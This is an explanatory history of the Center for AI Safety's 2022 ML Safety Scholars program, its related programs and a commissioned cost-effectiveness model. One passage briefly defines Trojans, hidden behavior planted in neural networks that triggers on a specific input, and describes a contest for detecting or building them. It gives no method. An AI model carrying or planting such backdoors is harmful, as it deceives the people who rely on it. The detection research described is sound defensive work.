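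He also proposed opening applications earlier. But in his first replies on the forum, he had seen some benefit in keeping them open fairly late, for people who had failed to get other summer positions because they did not know machine learning. MLSS was meant for these students. Opening in the winter and closing in late spring would have served both these students and those who apply early.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) never used these eligibility rules or this selection process for a second MLSS class. Its shorter course that fall was for students who already had a background in deep learning, according to its *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*.

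## The program's place in the Center for AI Safety's early field-building

In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained the thinking behind *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and said he wanted more than a third of all machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He argued that the problems in the paper needed thousands of researchers, because safe systems depend on many small improvements that only a large community, not the small EA community alone, could make quickly.

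He planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. To avoid alienating academics, he and his co-authors left the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) out of the paper and only hinted at existential risk. He also wanted people already working on alignment to welcome serious researchers "who do not post on internet forums".

In May 2022, the month they announced MLSS, Hendrycks and Woodside began publishing a series of posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted safety researchers to copy what had worked in machine learning by breaking a distant goal into small problems, measuring progress, and persuading anonymous reviewers. They also wanted researchers to show by measurement that a safety method did not make AI more capable in general, since thousands of people doing safety work carelessly could speed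 up AI development. They thought safety depended on incentives and culture as well as technical work, which was another reason to involve the wider research community.

MLSS's teaching followed this approach. Scholars learned deep learning before safety, and they judged the strengths and weaknesses of published papers much as a reviewer would. One scholar told Woodside, "I felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher."

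The recruitment fits the strategy less well. Hendrycks hoped to interest machine-learning researchers in safety, but MLSS mostly taught machine learning to students who already cared about safety, and the organizers advertised on internet forums to find them. The class of about 100 was also much smaller than the thousands he wanted. The organizers may have seen MLSS as a way to train a few committed people who would later draw in others, but this is a guess. In the announcement, they said only that they hoped to produce "knowledgeable and motivated undergraduates" who could work on pressing research problems.

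### Programs for beginners and for researchers

Most of CAIS's other early programs were for people who could already do research.

| Program | Dates | Audience | Money for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS | June–August 2022 | Undergraduates; no machine learning needed | Up to $4,500 each |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 19 July–5 November 2022 | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | $50,000 in prizes |
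| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | Papers due 30 September 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | $100,000 in prizes |
| Introduction to ML Safety | 26 September–18 November 2022 | People who already knew deep learning | $1,000 each, if eligible to work in the US |
| Philosophy Fellowship | 9 January–4 August 2023; advertised from August 2022 | Philosophers with a PhD or studying for one | $80,000 each |

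A Trojan is hidden behavior that someone has planted in a neural network. The network works normally until a particular trigger appears. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, invited contestants to find Trojans using a new dataset of more than 6,000 networks, or to build ones that were hard to find. CodaLab's page for the following year's contest, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, lists 175 participants in the main 2022 track and between 53 and 72 in each of the other three, though some people may have entered more than one track. Sidney Hough was also an organizer, and the contest opened a month into MLSS, so it may be what occupied Mazeika and Hough that summer.

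The workshop took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and covered the same four problems as the MLSS safety course. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half the prize money was for the best papers and half was for papers that discussed how their work could reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI. This was close to what Hendrycks had proposed, since researchers could win money and recognition at a conference they already respected. Two other contests, on forecasting world events and recognizing moral ambiguity, had pages on the same website as the safety course and offered $725,000 in total.

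The Philosophy Fellowship was for people new to AI but not to research. In its *Research Fellow* advertisement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asked for exceptional research ability but no experience with AI. It offered each fellow a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, together worth about 18 full MLSS stipends. Fellows could produce work quickly, while most Scholars were years away from publishing anything. The *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page dates the first draft paper to 20 February 2023, six weeks after the fellowship began, and CAIS later counted more than 25 papers.

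Funders also supported this side of CAIS's work after FTX collapsed. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $1,433,000 for the philosophy fellowship, the NeurIPS prizes and a workshop on adversarial robustness (making systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them). The grant record, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), does not mention MLSS. Nor does the Center for AI Safety's *About Us*, an early page for philosophers that lists a NeurIPS workshop, an online course and competitions as current projects. That page is undated, so CAIS may have written it after the summer course ended.

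### From MLSS to a shorter course

The MLSS Scholars were the first class to test Introduction to ML Safety. Hendrycks had been working on the course for eight months when CAIS released it publicly on 6 August 2022, so he had begun around the end of 2021, well before the team thought of MLSS. According to the announced timetable, the Scholars had just finished week seven by the release date and were still partway through the material. CAIS called the course a beta version and said it would use the Scholars' feedback to improve it. Woodside later reported bugs in some of the summer's programming assignments and said he hoped to fix them.

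The course fit Hendrycks's strategy better than MLSS as a whole did. CAIS said that most existing teaching material was written for readers unusually open to the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. CAIS hoped to reach machine-learning researchers as well as undergraduates, and it did not want to assume that the researchers were this open. It also built the course from lectures, readings and assignments, like an ordinary university class, so that professors could teach it.

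On 13 September, CAIS announced that it would run this part of MLSS as a separate program. The fall program lasted eight weeks and took at least five hours a week, for a total of at least 40 hours, compared with the 270 to 360 hours planned for MLSS. Applicants needed to know deep learning and multivariable calculus, but they did not have to be students. The program had one track for people new to AI safety and another for people who already understood the arguments about existential risk.

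The stipend was $1,000, or $25 an hour for someone who did the minimum, a higher hourly rate than the MLSS organizers had planned. CAIS could pay only people eligible to work in the United States, though others could take the course unpaid. Many of the MLSS graduates from abroad would have received no stipend under this rule.

The shorter course fixed one weakness of MLSS, the lack of leaders for small-group discussions. CAIS recruited facilitators who already knew deep learning and AI safety, and paid them about $30 an hour to run a weekly session. But the fall program gave even less notice than MLSS had, with eight days for participants to apply and five for facilitators.

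The main thing the fall program dropped was the teaching of machine learning, including the deep-learning part, which 62% of graduates had rated "very useful" and Woodside wanted to lengthen. Most MLSS graduates had not taken a university course in the subject before the summer, so many of them would probably not have qualified for the new program.

CAIS ran the short course again from 12 June 2023, this time with a $500 stipend. CAIS advised anyone who lacked the background to take the MIT course first, then the Michigan or NYU one. Scholars had taken these courses in the first five weeks of MLSS, but newcomers now had to complete them without assistants, deadlines or pay.

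Woodside gave similar advice in May 2023, when a reader of the announcement by TW123 and colleagues asked for an equivalent to MLSS. He suggested that the reader take one of the many online machine-learning courses on their own, and then the safety course. CAIS was therefore sending beginners back to studying alone, which MLSS had been designed to improve on.

The shorter course was much cheaper. Sixty-three stipends of $1,000 would have cost $63,000, about a quarter of what MLSS paid its graduates. But CAIS does not seem to have planned from the start to replace MLSS with the shorter course. On 1 November 2022, well into the fall course, Woodside was still writing about "the next MLSS". CAIS must have dropped the plan for another MLSS over the next six months.

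### The cost-effectiveness model

MLSS did badly in an analysis that CAIS commissioned. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published on 10 July 2023, compared it with three other ways of spending money on students. The comparison used quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

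The modelers calculated the QARYs from one student's career as follows:

QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ H(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the value of the student's expected job compared with a research scientist's, and A is the student's research ability. The integral runs over the 60 years from the start of the program. In each year t, H is the time spent on research, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity compared with the student's peak, D is the discount for work done later, and K is the chance the student is still in AI. The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it.

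The modelers added these factors in steps, starting with a simple case in which each student had a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, worked for 58 years, and switched from a topic with no safety value to adversarial robustness. That gives 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs per student. MLSS came to 64 QARYs on a budget of $330,000, which implies about 55 students.

They then replaced the flat 2% with estimates of how many students would seriously pursue safety research, get into a top PhD program and find a research job. They counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. This raised the total for MLSS to 90.

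Adjusting for ability and topic raised the figure again, to 340. The ability adjustment lowered it slightly, because the modelers put Scholars at about 0.9 times the average for machine-learning researchers, but the topic adjustment raised it by more. CAIS considered research on Trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and some other topics a hundred times as relevant, so a few students moving into those areas could raise the average considerably.

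The last step cut the total to 6.4 QARYs, or 19 per $1 million. The modelers allowed for people who leave AI and for the years before researchers reach their peak, and they valued research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as one done today. Most Scholars would do most of their research later than that.

The table shows how the four programs compared, in QARYs per $1 million, as the modelers added each factor.

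| Factors included | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate research stipends | Atlas Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 190 | 520 | 560 | 15 |
| Also career prospects | 270 | 470 | 2,600 | 39 |
| Also ability and topic | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Also productivity, leaving AI and delay | 19 | 140 | 340 | 4.7 |

The student group was a composite of expensive, active groups at top universities. The research stipends went to undergraduates whom CAIS had connected with ML safety research projects. Atlas was a ten-day program for selected high school students, with scholarships that made it very costly per person. The modelers counted only technical safety research, and Atlas had broader aims. For comparison, they estimated that paying a very talented PhD student to study Trojans for five years would produce 35 QARYs per $1 million, nearly twice the figure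 for MLSS.

The modelers wrote that MLSS suffered most from how little it changed the relevance of students' later research. The table only partly supports this. Adding ability and topic multiplied the MLSS figure by about 4, compared with 6 for the student group, 7 for the stipends and 9 for Atlas, so MLSS gained least. But the final figure for the stipends was about 18 times that for MLSS, and ability and topic together account for less than a factor of two. Lower cost per student accounts for a factor of about three, and better career prospects for slightly more than three. MLSS cost more per student partly because it paid beginners for a whole summer, and their inexperience partly explains their worse prospects.

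### How much weight the model can bear

The modelers had mostly guessed at the inputs, and they said the results should support decisions, not determine them. The topic weights matter most. The modelers said two plausible views about which research is relevant could lead to estimates of a program's impact that differ by a factor of a thousand. The weights were largely CAIS's opinions, so someone who disagreed with its research priorities would have little reason to accept the totals.

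The 20% discount is also debatable. The modelers argued that young research fields grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence, and they thought even 30% was plausible. They acknowledged the opposing view that the most useful safety work may have to wait for more advanced AI. The choice of discount barely affects how MLSS compares with the research stipends, since students in both would start research at about the same time. It matters much more when comparing MLSS with programs for working researchers. The modelers estimated 390 QARYs per $1 million for the Trojan Detection Challenge and 3,300 for the NeurIPS workshop, but a lower discount would narrow the gap between these programs and MLSS.

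Readers had trouble tracing the model's inputs. One could not tell how the modelers had estimated differences in ability, and wanted to know which numbers came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence such as surveys. Another asked how funding one scientist for a year could produce 84 QARYs. The modelers had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, and had then discounted slightly. A third looked for the tenfold ability in the published code but found every ability setting equal to one.

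The low score for MLSS is therefore weak evidence about how much research the program produced. Its ranking below undergraduate research stipends is more believable, because much of the difference comes from the stipends costing less and going to students who were already close to doing research. The model probably does not explain why CAIS ended MLSS, because it was published ten weeks after Woodside confirmed there would be no second summer. The staff may have seen earlier versions, however. The modelers expected the shorter course to be more cost-effective, but did not publish an estimate for it with the others.

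### What became of the Scholars

Woodside wrote that the real test of MLSS would be a survey, which he planned for spring 2023, of what students were doing and how the course had helped them. CAIS does not appear to have published results from such a survey or any other record of the graduates' careers.

A survey that spring would have been too early to show much, because most of the people who had completed the program were still undergraduates. Those who had started university in fall 2022 would normally finish a four-year degree in 2026. The survey would also have needed a comparison group, because many Scholars were interested in AI safety before they applied. The roughly 350 applicants whom CAIS turned down could have served as one, although their applications were probably weaker on average.

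The remaining evidence is comments from the end of the summer, which Woodside selected. One graduate wrote that MLSS had "definitely altered the course of my career". Another was planning a reading group on ML safety at their university and credited the program for it. A third was still fairly unsure whether they were a good fit for technical research. The comments show that some students left with plans they had not had in June, but not whether they carried them out.

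### What CAIS offers newcomers now

By 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was reaching many more beginners, but teaching them different material. Its *Work overview* lists *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a nontechnical textbook and online course on AI and its risks. It also lists Introduction to AI Safety, a course offered with the online education company Coursera, which covers what drives AI development, the main risks and how to govern them. CAIS advertises the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* course on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, with the words "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders".

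CAIS still offers money and computing mainly to people with research experience. It gives safety researchers free use of a computing cluster, and its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 in prizes for new ways to measure AI risks. In the summer of 2026, it ran a paid three-month fellowship in San Francisco on AI's effects on society. Applicants did not need to have studied AI, but according to its *AI and Society Fellowship* listing, they had to be professors, hold or be studying for a PhD or law degree, or have equivalent research experience.
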